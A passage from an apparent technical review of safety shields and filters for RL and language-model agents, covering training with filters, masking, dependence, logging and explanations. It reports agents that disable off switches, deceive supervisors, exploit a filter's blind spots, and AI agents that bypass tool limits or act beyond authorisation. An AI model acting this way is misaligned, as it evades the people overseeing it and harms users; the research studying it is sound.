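| After training | By the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Before training | Not needed | 6,912 | Not applicable |

The agent that trained with the shield had a 39 per cent lower cost than the agent with random substitute actions. Choosing substitutes to minimise cost instead closed only about a seventh of that gap and raised the number of interventions by 29 per cent.

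Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions. For example, if the agent has learned to brake the car at the last moment, a shield that makes it brake earlier disrupts the rest of its strategy. An agent trained with the shield learns the best way to drive within the shield's limits. The other systems showed the same general pattern. Unshielded agents performed best when the penalty for violations was small, but were unsafe. Larger penalties made them safer but did not guarantee safety.

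In this comparison, the shield used during training offered the agent only safe actions, while the one added after training corrected actions the agent had already chosen. The results therefore cannot separate the benefit of training with a shield from the benefit of placing it before the choice.

### Training a drone with its filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew all their agents with a filter after action selection, but trained only some of them with it. At every step, the predictive filter searched for a sequence of commands that would bring the drone to a known safe region, and it changed the agent's command as little as possible.

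The researchers changed training in three ways. They filtered the agent's actions, subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The task was to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with a maximum return of 250. The drone had to stay within an area slightly smaller than the figure, so it couldn't follow the path exactly.

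One aim was to reduce chattering, in which an agent keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps correcting it. The researchers measured chattering by how sharply the commands changed from step to step. All the returns and command changes in the table come from simulated flights with the filter on.

| Training method | Return | Change in commands | Training steps that broke a limit | Time per training step |
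|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

Without its filter, the agent in the first row had a return of 222.1, so adding the filter after training reduced its return by about 10 per cent. Training with the filter and a correction weight of 1 raised the filtered return by 7 per cent and more than halved the change in commands. This return was only 2 per cent higher than that of the best agent trained with an ordinary penalty, a small difference given that returns varied by about 14 points between flights and training runs. The few remaining violations in training occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed its limits slightly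 when it could not otherwise find a solution.

The larger gain was that agents needed less experience. Those that trained with filtered actions and safe starting states reached 80 per cent of their final return in a tenth of the steps needed in ordinary training, and passed a return of 200 in 40 per cent of the steps. But each step took about five times as long with all three changes, so an agent would need roughly twice as much computing time to reach 200. Training with a filter therefore makes most sense when experience is scarce, for example when a real drone has to collect it.

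Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained agents in a more detailed simulator and flew them on a real Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. The maximum return was 375. The agent trained without a filter or penalty scored 263.5, and the best agent trained with the filter scored 316.1, a gain of 20 per cent. An agent trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and its commands changed less sharply than those of the best filtered agent (144 compared with 200). A larger correction weight reduced the sharpness of the filtered agent's commands to 154, but also lowered its return to 305.5.

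A simple penalty for violations, without a filter in the training loop, therefore gave most of the improvement over training with neither. The filter had a clearer advantage in safety during training. In preparation for the real flights, the filter-trained agent with the best return broke a limit in 6.3 per cent of training steps, compared with 14.3 per cent for the agent trained with only the penalty and 47.7 per cent for the agent trained with neither.

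### Choosing a better replacement

When retraining is not possible, another option is to make the filter choose its replacement actions more carefully. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* applies this approach to Dyna-Q, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and a model of its environment.

If the agent's plan is unsafe at any point in the next few steps, the shield copies the values for nearby states. It then simulates moves from those states, replacing any unsafe move with a safe one, and updates the copied values with the results. The agent chooses its next move using the updated values, and the shield checks that move before the agent makes it. The original values stay unchanged, so a temporary obstacle does not distort what the agent learned earlier.

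The researchers trained an agent on small grids and then changed them. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the agent's route length as a multiple of the shortest possible one, averaged over several starting points.

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop instead of making an unsafe move | Never arrived | 1.000 |
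| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | Never arrived | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Agent retrained on the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |

When there were new obstacles, looking one step further ahead kept the agent from getting stuck and let it find a route within about 6 per cent of the shortest. Stopping worked best at the gate because the best plan was to wait for it to open. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been quicker, but an agent that could only stop would have kept waiting.

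These grids had at most 49 cells and few moving objects. Looking ahead becomes harder when obstacles can move freely. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. A shield that had to avoid all of them would block more than half of a 49-cell grid.

### Time per step

A filter also takes time to run. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that replacement with a fixed fallback needs only one check, however many actions there are, whereas masking usually requires checking every action. But a program can compute a mask while the policy is still running, because the mask depends only on the state. An override has to wait for the proposed action.

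The table shows how much time some of these filters added per step. The drone figures come from training in simulation, and the grid figures are relative to the retrained agent.

| Filter | Added time per step |
|---|---|
| Predictive filter, simulated drone with 12 state variables | About 9 ms |
| Predictive filter, simpler drone model with 6 state variables | About 2 ms |
| Predictive Dyna-Q shield, horizon 1 | 207 to 432 ms |
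| Predictive Dyna-Q shield, horizon 2 | 236 to 1,046 ms |

The first drone chose a command every 20 milliseconds, so a 9-millisecond delay would fit but use almost half the available time. The Dyna-Q shield would be far too slow for such a drone. A longer horizon slows the shield further, so the better routes in the obstacle grid required slower decisions.

Tool-call gates can take longer because a language model may need several seconds to write a call. Liu and colleagues' gate added only about 2 milliseconds on average, even with a model judging unclear commands.

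A gate that sends every call to a large language model could add much more delay, so developers try to limit how many calls it sends. OpenAI's sandbox, for example, left only 7.2 per cent of Codex's sampled actions for the reviewer. If a review took 5 seconds, the average delay would be 0.36 seconds per action, although the agent would still wait the full 5 seconds for each reviewed action. The two stages of Anthropic's classifier save time in a similar way.

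A refusal can add more time than the check itself, because the model has to write another call. How much it has to rewrite depends on where the filter acts. In Kamath and colleagues' test, sending the model back to resume writing from the tool's name used about 40 per cent fewer output tokens than rejecting the finished call and prompting the model again.

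## Which placements do agents come to depend on or work around?

Oh and colleagues' theorem on filtered learning assumes that the filter stays on and covers every action. Training can make both assumptions matter more, because the filter affects which behaviour earns reward.

Suppose the robot at the top of the staircase has trained with a filter. It may ignore the filter and keep proposing to move forward. It may depend on the filter, meaning that it is safe or successful only while the filter is on. Ignoring and depending often go together, since a robot that still proposes moving forward will fall as soon as somebody switches the filter off. The robot may also work around the filter by acting so that the filter doesn't apply. For example, it may head for a second staircase that the filter doesn't cover, where it can fall even while the filter is on.

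### A model of modified actions

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) studied a learning agent that a person sometimes interrupts by making it follow a different policy for a while. Roughly, the agent is safely interruptible if the interruptions don't stop it from learning the policy that would be best without them. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, has this property. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, must be modified to have it.

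Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work from interruptions to any rule that changes an agent's actions. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the ordinary kind:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a filter, it equals π(a | s), the policy's own probability for the action. With a mask, it equals the masked probability.

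The function takes the whole policy as an input, not just the action proposed in the current state. It can therefore describe a supervisor who, before letting the agent act, tests how it would behave in other states or examines the activity inside its neural network.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an algorithm may learn to avoid such a rule. An algorithm with an "adversarial state incentive" favours policies that lead to states where the rule interferes less, for instance by hiding from a supervisor. One with an "adversarial policy incentive" favours policies that get past the rule in the current state, for instance by appearing harmless on inspection.

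### Four algorithms under one supervisor

Langlois and Everitt built a small task called Simulation-Oversight to compare algorithms. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. It can then complete the task honestly, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

In 10 per cent of cases, the program sends the agent to the place it didn't choose, so that it gets experience of both. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would choose "exploit" there, the supervisor makes the agent abort.

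Q-learning keeps a table of values, Q(s, a). After each step, it moves the entry for the executed action towards

reward + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. When the supervisor replaces "exploit" with "abort", the loss of 3 goes into the entry for "abort". The entry for "exploit" still holds the 3 points that it earns on the rare occasions when the supervisor lets it through. The maximum therefore treats reality as worth 3. Ignoring the discount factor, choosing reality appears to be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, while choosing the simulation appears to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The agent chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw, and loses 3 points. More training doesn't help, because P_A does not appear in the formula.

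Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct without a filter, as long as every action takes effect infinitely often in every state.

Sarsa replaces Q-learning's maximum with the value of a single next action. It has two versions when a filter can change that action. "Virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, so it ignores the override and learns the same policy as Q-learning. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that took effect, so it learns that "abort" follows the choice of reality. This makes reality worth 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 and the simulation 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so the agent chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes. If it ends up in reality anyway, it still tries to exploit the flaw, because empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for one in the current step.

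Evolution strategies try many variations of the whole policy and move towards those with the highest total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions. The supervisor's check affects that total, so policies that pass it have an advantage. The resulting agent behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward implied |
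|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. None learned to be honest in both places, although that policy would have earned 1.8 on average, more than any other except the deceptive one.

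Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. Virtual Sarsa ignores changes to its actions even though it is on-policy. This makes it a counterexample to what earlier researchers had suspected, that off-policy algorithms ignore such changes and on-policy ones don't.

### The off switch and the whisky

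In another test, an agent must cross a grid to reach a goal. A supervisor may stop the agent on the way, unless the agent first detours to disable its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa mostly learned to leave the switch alone, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies learned to disable it.

A related test shows a drawback of ignoring interventions. A bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path, and drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because they ignored this change to their actions too. The two algorithms that disabled the off switch avoided the bottle.

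The designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing which changes to the agent's actions the algorithm treats as part of the environment. If the agent's records contain the moves it proposed rather than the random moves it made, Q-learning learns that drinking makes the goal harder to reach. Langlois and Everitt note that this only works when the change depends solely on the state and the agent's choice in that state, so it would not work for the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight, who also considers what the policy would do in other states.

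These convergence proofs are for algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. They don't cover the large neural networks that control most modern agents.

### What this implies for each placement

When a filter acts after the agent selects an action, the designer's choice of learning signal also determines whether the agent has a reason to avoid the filter. Q-learning ignores overrides if its records contain the executed actions. If they contain the proposed actions, the filter becomes part of the environment, and the agent learns to prefer states where the filter interferes less.

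This preference is harmless if the filter covers every state correctly, because the agent can only move between safe states. It becomes dangerous when the filter has gaps or the agent can switch it off. Penalizing interventions teaches the agent to stop proposing unsafe actions, but it also strengthens this preference and can teach the agent to seek out states the filter doesn't cover.

A mask that depends on the state has a similar effect. Suppose the agent can enter one of two rooms. Each room has an action worth 10 and another worth 4, but the mask forbids the better action in the first room. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner that applies the mask to its training targets values entering the first room at 3.6 and the second at 9. It will choose the second room whether the better action is safe there or the designer forgot to mask it. If the learner left the mask out of its targets,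 it would value both rooms at 9 and have no reason to avoid the first, but it would expect a return there that it could never obtain.

One advantage of a mask that depends only on the state is that an agent can't get a more permissive mask by making its policy look harmless.

When the filter is a layer inside the policy, the learning algorithm adjusts the network based on the filtered actions, so it takes the filter into account. An agent trained this way has the same reason to prefer states with looser constraints. A filter that inspects the network's internal activity adds another risk, because an algorithm that only maximises reward may favour networks whose activity looks acceptable to the filter, regardless of how they then act.

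Strict filters also undermine the proof that overrides don't affect the values learned by Q-learning. The proof requires every action to take effect repeatedly, but a strict filter never lets an unsafe action through, so the agent's estimate of that action's value stays where it started.

### Dependence after training

Hamilton and colleagues tested dependence directly by evaluating the 880 agents they had trained with the filter on and off. They counted an agent as dependent if its performance dropped sharply without the filter.

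In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another one. To dock successfully, it must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The task has a two-dimensional version and a three-dimensional one.

The table gives the share of successful attempts for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation. The researchers trained ten agents for each row and tested each agent 100 times. Their filter simulated a backup controller and handed control to it when necessary.

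| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Agents depended on the filter most clearly in two-dimensional docking, where those trained without a penalty succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the filter and 34 per cent without it. Training with a penalty reduced the drop from 58 percentage points to 27, but also lowered success with the filter on. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with a penalty did as well without the filter as with it. The pendulum agents in the table showed no dependence, with or without a penalty.

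Agents trained in the same way did not all become dependent on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to chance, since the agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random events in training. Dependence was more common with proximal policy optimisation than with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. The researchers did not test how the size of the penalty affects dependence.

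Agents can also depend on a filter even when their success rate barely changes without it. In two-dimensional docking, the researchers tried another filter that used a formula for the safe set instead of a simulation. Agents trained with this filter and no penalty succeeded 85 per cent of the time with it on and 83 per cent with it off. But with it off, they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. Agents trained with the filter and a penalty broke one in about 1 step out of 700.

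Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke a limit in about half of their steps, so the filter had not made the first group unsafe. It had kept those agents safe during training without teaching them to be safe on their own.

On the pendulum task, the strongest dependence on the filter came from recording the executed actions instead of the proposed ones. Agents trained this way with proximal policy optimisation kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter on, but needed about 28 interventions per episode. With the filter off, the pendulum went out of bounds after 65 steps on average. Soft actor-critic agents trained with the same kind of records balanced it equally well with the filter on or off.

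All of these filters acted after the agent chose an action. Agents trained with a mask probably depend on it even more, because they never learn to reject forbidden actions.

### Is dependence harmful if the filter stays on?

A designer who plans to keep the filter permanently may not mind if the agent depends on it. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its agents choose both a command and how long to wait before sending the next one. Longer waits save computing time and network traffic, but the machine could go out of control during them. At each decision, a filter predicts the machine's next state. If the prediction crosses a safety threshold, a backup controller takes over and uses the shortest interval. The filter remains on after training, so the agent can concentrate on performance.

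The researchers compared these agents with others trained without the filter and its penalty. The table shows the average interval between commands, in seconds.

| Machine | With filter | Without filter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 1.45 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.308 | 0.167 | 1.84 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 0.281 | 0.222 | 1.27 |

The cart and the drone also strayed further from their target positions without the filter. This comparison shows that the filter helped the agents learn to wait longer. It doesn't show how an agent trained with the filter would behave without it, which Hamilton and colleagues measured.

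An agent's reliance on a safety filter can be hard to notice in normal conditions. In Haroon and colleagues' tests, the best cart agent needed the backup in only 0.04 per cent of its decisions. When they made the cart 30 per cent lighter than in the model, this rose to about 14 per cent, and the filter kept the cart stable. Removing the filter because it rarely intervened would have left the agent without it when the cart's weight changed.

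Past good behaviour is also weak evidence if the agent is still learning. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the video game *Pong* without letting its paddle enter a zone near the bottom of the screen. A filter blocked every attempt, and the agent lost reward each time. After mastering the game, it still tried to enter the zone about once every 80 episodes. The probability of a forbidden move rose and fell between one in a billion and three in ten, because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its most likely action.

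Keeping the filter on is therefore a reasonable plan, but it makes the filter's reliability more important. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but won't be there afterwards, so the car must not learn to rely on the supervisor.

### A learned filter with blind spots

The filter in *Pong* was a neural network called the Blocker. One of the researchers first watched the agent play for about four hours and blocked catastrophic moves. The Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over the blocking.

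In *Pong*, the Blocker stopped every agent from entering the forbidden zone, even agents it had not trained on. These included agents with different architectures, agents with a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously been rewarded for entering the zone. The rule was simple, however, and the network only had to recognise when the paddle was near the bottom of the screen.

*Road Runner* was harder. The agent controls a bird escaping from a coyote, and Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. The game's scoring rewarded some of these deaths, because an agent that died at the right moment could repeat part of the first level, where it earned points more easily than on the second.

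The Blocker prevented most deaths at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found a part of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and learned to die there. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no filter.

The agent learned to exploit the Blocker's mistakes without needing to know that the Blocker existed. It tried many situations at random and earned extra points in those the Blocker misjudged. Training then made the same behaviour more likely.

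The researchers looked through the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had learned from and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After retraining, deaths fell from about 2,000 to about 100 per million frames but did not stop. An agent with no oversight had about 5,000 deaths per million frames.

A better-behaved agent can make such a filter slower to train. In *Pong*, the Blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The untrained agent made an attempt about once every 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation, a person could collect enough examples in just over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, attempts were so rare that collecting 120 would have taken about 110 days.

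Moving the Blocker to before the agent chooses an action would not have solved the problem in *Road Runner*, because a mask computed by the same network would have allowed the same fatal moves in the same part of the screen. An exact shield has no such gaps for a learning agent to find, as long as its model is correct.

### Looking for another route within one task

The *Road Runner* agent needed millions of frames to find a way past its filter, and the workaround became part of its policy. A language-model agent can look for another route within a single task, without any change to its parameters. It reads that a call has failed or that a gate has refused the call, and tries something else. The agent normally keeps nothing from this search after the task ends.

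Developers often want agents to try again after a gate blocks an action. In Mou and colleagues' tests, agents completed more tasks when a gate returned feedback instead of stopping them. But the next attempt may reach the forbidden result in a way the gate doesn't recognise. If developers later trained the model on its successful runs without removing these cases, it could learn the workaround permanently, much as the *Road Runner* agent did.

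Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Two involved working around a limit: Claude reached data that a website had restricted, and it bypassed limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. The other two were submitting a sensitive form on a real website and running commands on a server through a software flaw. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. The limit on the fetching tool is the closest to a safety filter as defined here, since the others belonged to outside websites and systems.

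*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The cutoff replaced limits on how Claude used the web and acted as a filter before action selection, because Claude could no longer choose to use the live web.

In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 without some of its usual filters, the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but the testers had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Without matching runs that had the safeguards on, nobody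 can tell how many of these actions they would have stopped.

Anthropic assessed earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests and found that its models never stopped working on the exercises they had been given and never tried to hide what they had done. In some cases, though, they tried to stop the task. This behavior is more consistent with looking for a way to finish the task than with a learned habit of avoiding filters. It is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 still attacked a target after the researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the target was real.

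One way to prevent such a search is to end the task at the first serious attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags a tool call, it blocks the call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent loses the chance to find a legitimate alternative, but it can't use the refusal to plan another attempt. Ordinary tool-call gates usually allow more attempts because most of the calls they refuse are less serious.

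### How often agents exceed their authority

Incidents show that agents sometimes take actions their users did not authorise, but not how often. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the frequency in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using 286 tasks based on 44 real cases. For each task, they wrote down the user's request, what would count as completing it, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post from the user's account.

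The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. In 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, the agent took at least one of the listed unauthorised actions. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations. The true rate could be higher, because agents may also have taken unauthorised actions that were not on the list.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the unauthorised actions unblocked and made sure that the agent could complete each task without them. Their figure therefore measures how much a filter would have to catch, not the rate at which agents get past filters.

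Agents took unauthorised actions at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) as with high effort (19.1 per cent). They also sometimes finished the task without respecting the user's limits, as 19.1 per cent of completed runs included an unauthorised action.

Some of the other results affect what a filter should check for. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 17.6 per cent of runs when an attacker had planted instructions, but in 23.5 per cent when they faced only ordinary pressures. A filter designed solely against prompt injection would miss many unauthorised actions. A filter that checked only for harm would also miss many, because 36.6 per cent of the runs with unauthorised actions came from tasks where those actions caused no direct harm to safety or privacy.

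A fixed list of tools would not help much either, because one user might let the agent delete files while another only lets it suggest deletions. The filter has to know what the user asked for, whether it sets permissions in advance or judges a finished call.

Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 per cent of runs in which they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But the agents decided when to ask, so the runs in which they asked may have differed in other ways. A gate that made every agent ask might not achieve the same reduction, especially with real users. The simulated user in these tests always refused unauthorised proposals, whereas the testers in Anthropic's permission study approved most of the dangerous commands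 they saw.

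## Which placement shows people what the agent tried to do?

A filter can make a dangerous agent look well behaved, so the people responsible for it need to know what it tried to do as well as what it did. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three uses for such evidence: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents.

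Transparency also includes what the agent can find out about the filter. A developer can decide this separately from what people can see. For example, an override can log every unsafe proposal without notifying the agent, and a mask can show the agent its permitted actions without logging anything.

### What the log contains

Suppose the robot reaches the top of the staircase 1,000 times. With a filter after the choice, the log will contain about 600 proposals to go forward, each with the move that replaced it. With a mask, the log will show about 750 moves to the left and 250 back. A robot with no tendency to go forward, which chose left with probability 0.75 and back with probability 0.25, would produce the same log.

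An override's log has to include the proposed action as well as the executed one. If the filter always substitutes left, the executed moves alone would be 900 left and 100 back, which again doesn't show whether the agent tried the stairs. A filter that acts during the choice never receives a finished proposal, but the program can store the filter's input, such as the probabilities or the command before projection.

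Even a complete list of proposals can be misread. An agent that trained with an override and no penalty earned as much by proposing forward as by proposing the substitute, so it may have made its 600 proposals only because it had no reason to stop. With a penalty, the log will get shorter, either because the agent has learned the rule or because it now keeps to places the filter doesn't cover. The learning algorithm matters too, since some algorithms leave an agent's flaws visible to a supervisor, while under others the agent learns to hide them.

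### When a mask can be logged

A program could still record the policy's probabilities before it applies the mask. In the robot example, it would store 0.6 as the probability of going forward on each visit. This record is more informative than an override's log, which gives a good estimate of that probability only after many visits.

Logging the unmasked probabilities requires access to them, which providers of closed language models don't fully give. It also requires that the agent has learned something about the forbidden action, and an agent trained with a mask may not have. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask to harvest resources in their strategy game, then removed the mask. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agents tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. A log of the unmasked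 probabilities would have shown a strong tendency to give these orders, but only because the agents had never learned that the orders were useless.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out a related distortion. Training lowers the score of a permitted action that turned out badly but doesn't change a forbidden action's score. Suppose going left turns out badly for the robot, and an update lowers the score for left by 0.5 and raises the one for back by 0.5. The unmasked probability of going forward then rises from 60 to about 63 per cent, although the robot has learned nothing about the stairs.

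The record is more informative if the agent learned its preferences before anyone added the mask, as most language models do. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must write code to compute the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice is a function that the installed version of the software no longer has, so the mask blocks it.

| Function | Available | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
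|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | No | 57.44% | 0 |
| linalg.matrix_rank | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

As with "book_" in MENTOR, the mask has to allow the token "matrix". The model then gives "rank" a probability of 99.59 per cent, but the mask removes it, and the model usually writes "power" instead. Somebody reading only the finished code would think the model had misunderstood the task. The discarded prediction shows that the model had understood it but was using an outdated name.

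Li and colleagues use this information while the model is still writing. When the mask removes most of the probability, their program goes back and re-evaluates the earlier tokens. In the example, this cuts the chance of keeping "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent, so the model will probably find the correct function.

A program can also record how much freedom the mask left the model. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds up the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step. If the mask allows 8 tokens, then 1, then 4, the total is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 bits. A low total means the mask largely determined the text, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without the mask.

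Token probabilities still leave out much of what a finished proposal contains. If a mask blocks the tool name "send_email", reviewers can see from the log that the model was likely to call that tool, but not whom it would have emailed or what it would have written, because the model never generated those parts. A tool-call gate receives the whole call, including the recipient and the message. If the developer withholds a tool and never mentions it to the model, there may be no meaningful probability to record.

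### Explaining why the filter intervened

A user who reads a log entry such as "proposed forward, executed left" can't tell what was wrong with going forward. The shield itself is little help, since it is usually a large table of states and allowed actions. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn the table into decision trees, which the reader follows to an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

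Their method explains a decision at three levels. Suppose a car is 4 metres behind an obstacle and an operator asks why it may not keep its speed:

1. The first tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. The second tree shows that braking is the only safe action, because the distance is under 5 metres.
3. The third tree shows what would follow. If the car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 2 metres, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

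When outcomes are uncertain, the third tree collects the most probable ways for things to go wrong until their combined probability exceeds the permitted risk. In one test on a slippery grid, the paths collected for a move north had a combined probability of 0.08, which justified blocking the move because the limit was 0.075.

The table compares sizes for four versions of a motorway task. The trees' sizes are in nodes, and the last column is an average.

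| Task | Entries in shield | Single tree | First-level tree | Second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Splitting the explanation into levels helped most when the car could change speed. Rieder and colleagues measure clarity by size and leave a user study to future work, so it isn't known how well people follow a tree with 57 nodes.

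These explanations need only a state and an action, so they work for a mask as well as an override. They explain the filter's decision but not why the agent would select the action. The program can offer an explanation when it overrides an action, whereas under a mask the user has to notice that the robot never goes forward and ask why.

Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on users in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*. Their post-posed shield replaced unsafe moves and could substitute moves that the user preferred, such as going round obstacles clockwise. Whenever the shield changed a move, the robot explained the change by saying what would have happened without it. Each of the 26 participants watched four versions of the robot, with and without explanations and with and without attention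 to their preferences. They then rated how well they understood its moves, how well they could predict the next one, and how closely its behaviour matched their expectations.

Explanations alone made no significant difference. The robot that both followed preferences and explained its moves scored higher than each of the other three. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that participants felt disregarded when the robot explained its moves but ignored their preferences. The study was small, used a simple grid, and measured whether people felt they understood the robot, not whether their predictions were right.

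Explaining every intervention would also be tiresome. In one of Markgraf and colleagues' drone tests, the filter intervened about 190 times per episode. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked people about a robot that helps to clean a kitchen. Participants wanted explanations when the robot surprised them, and preferred short ones that gave its intention and the circumstances behind it. A filter could therefore log every intervention but explain only those that visibly change what the robot does.

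### Tracing a tool call back to its cause

After an accident, investigators may want to know whether the agent was trying to cause the harmful outcome. Cano Córdoba proposes measuring how much the agent could influence whether the outcome occurred, and how close its policy came to making the outcome as likely as possible. The method also generates similar situations and checks what the agent would have done in them. If a filter was on, investigators would have to apply these measures to the agent's own policy, because the filter also affects what the agent ends up doing.

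With a language-model agent, people also need to know what prompted the call. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, by Wang and colleagues, recommends recording an agent's run as a graph, which it calls execution provenance. The graph contains items such as requests, documents, tool results and memories, along with the steps that used or produced them. Its links distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it.

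In the attack on LeanGuard's shop agent, the graph would show that the hidden instruction influenced the gift-card charge, but that nothing supported the charge, because the customer had not agreed to it. A plain list of refused calls would show the charge but not what led to it, so the investigator would have to work that out.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few systems kept detailed records of this kind and used them for several purposes, such as auditing, safety and recovery. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tested the whole chain from evidence to outcome. They also found few reports of records that reveal tampering, which matters if an agent with a shell can edit its own log. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points and rated them without an independent second reader, so they may have missed some systems.

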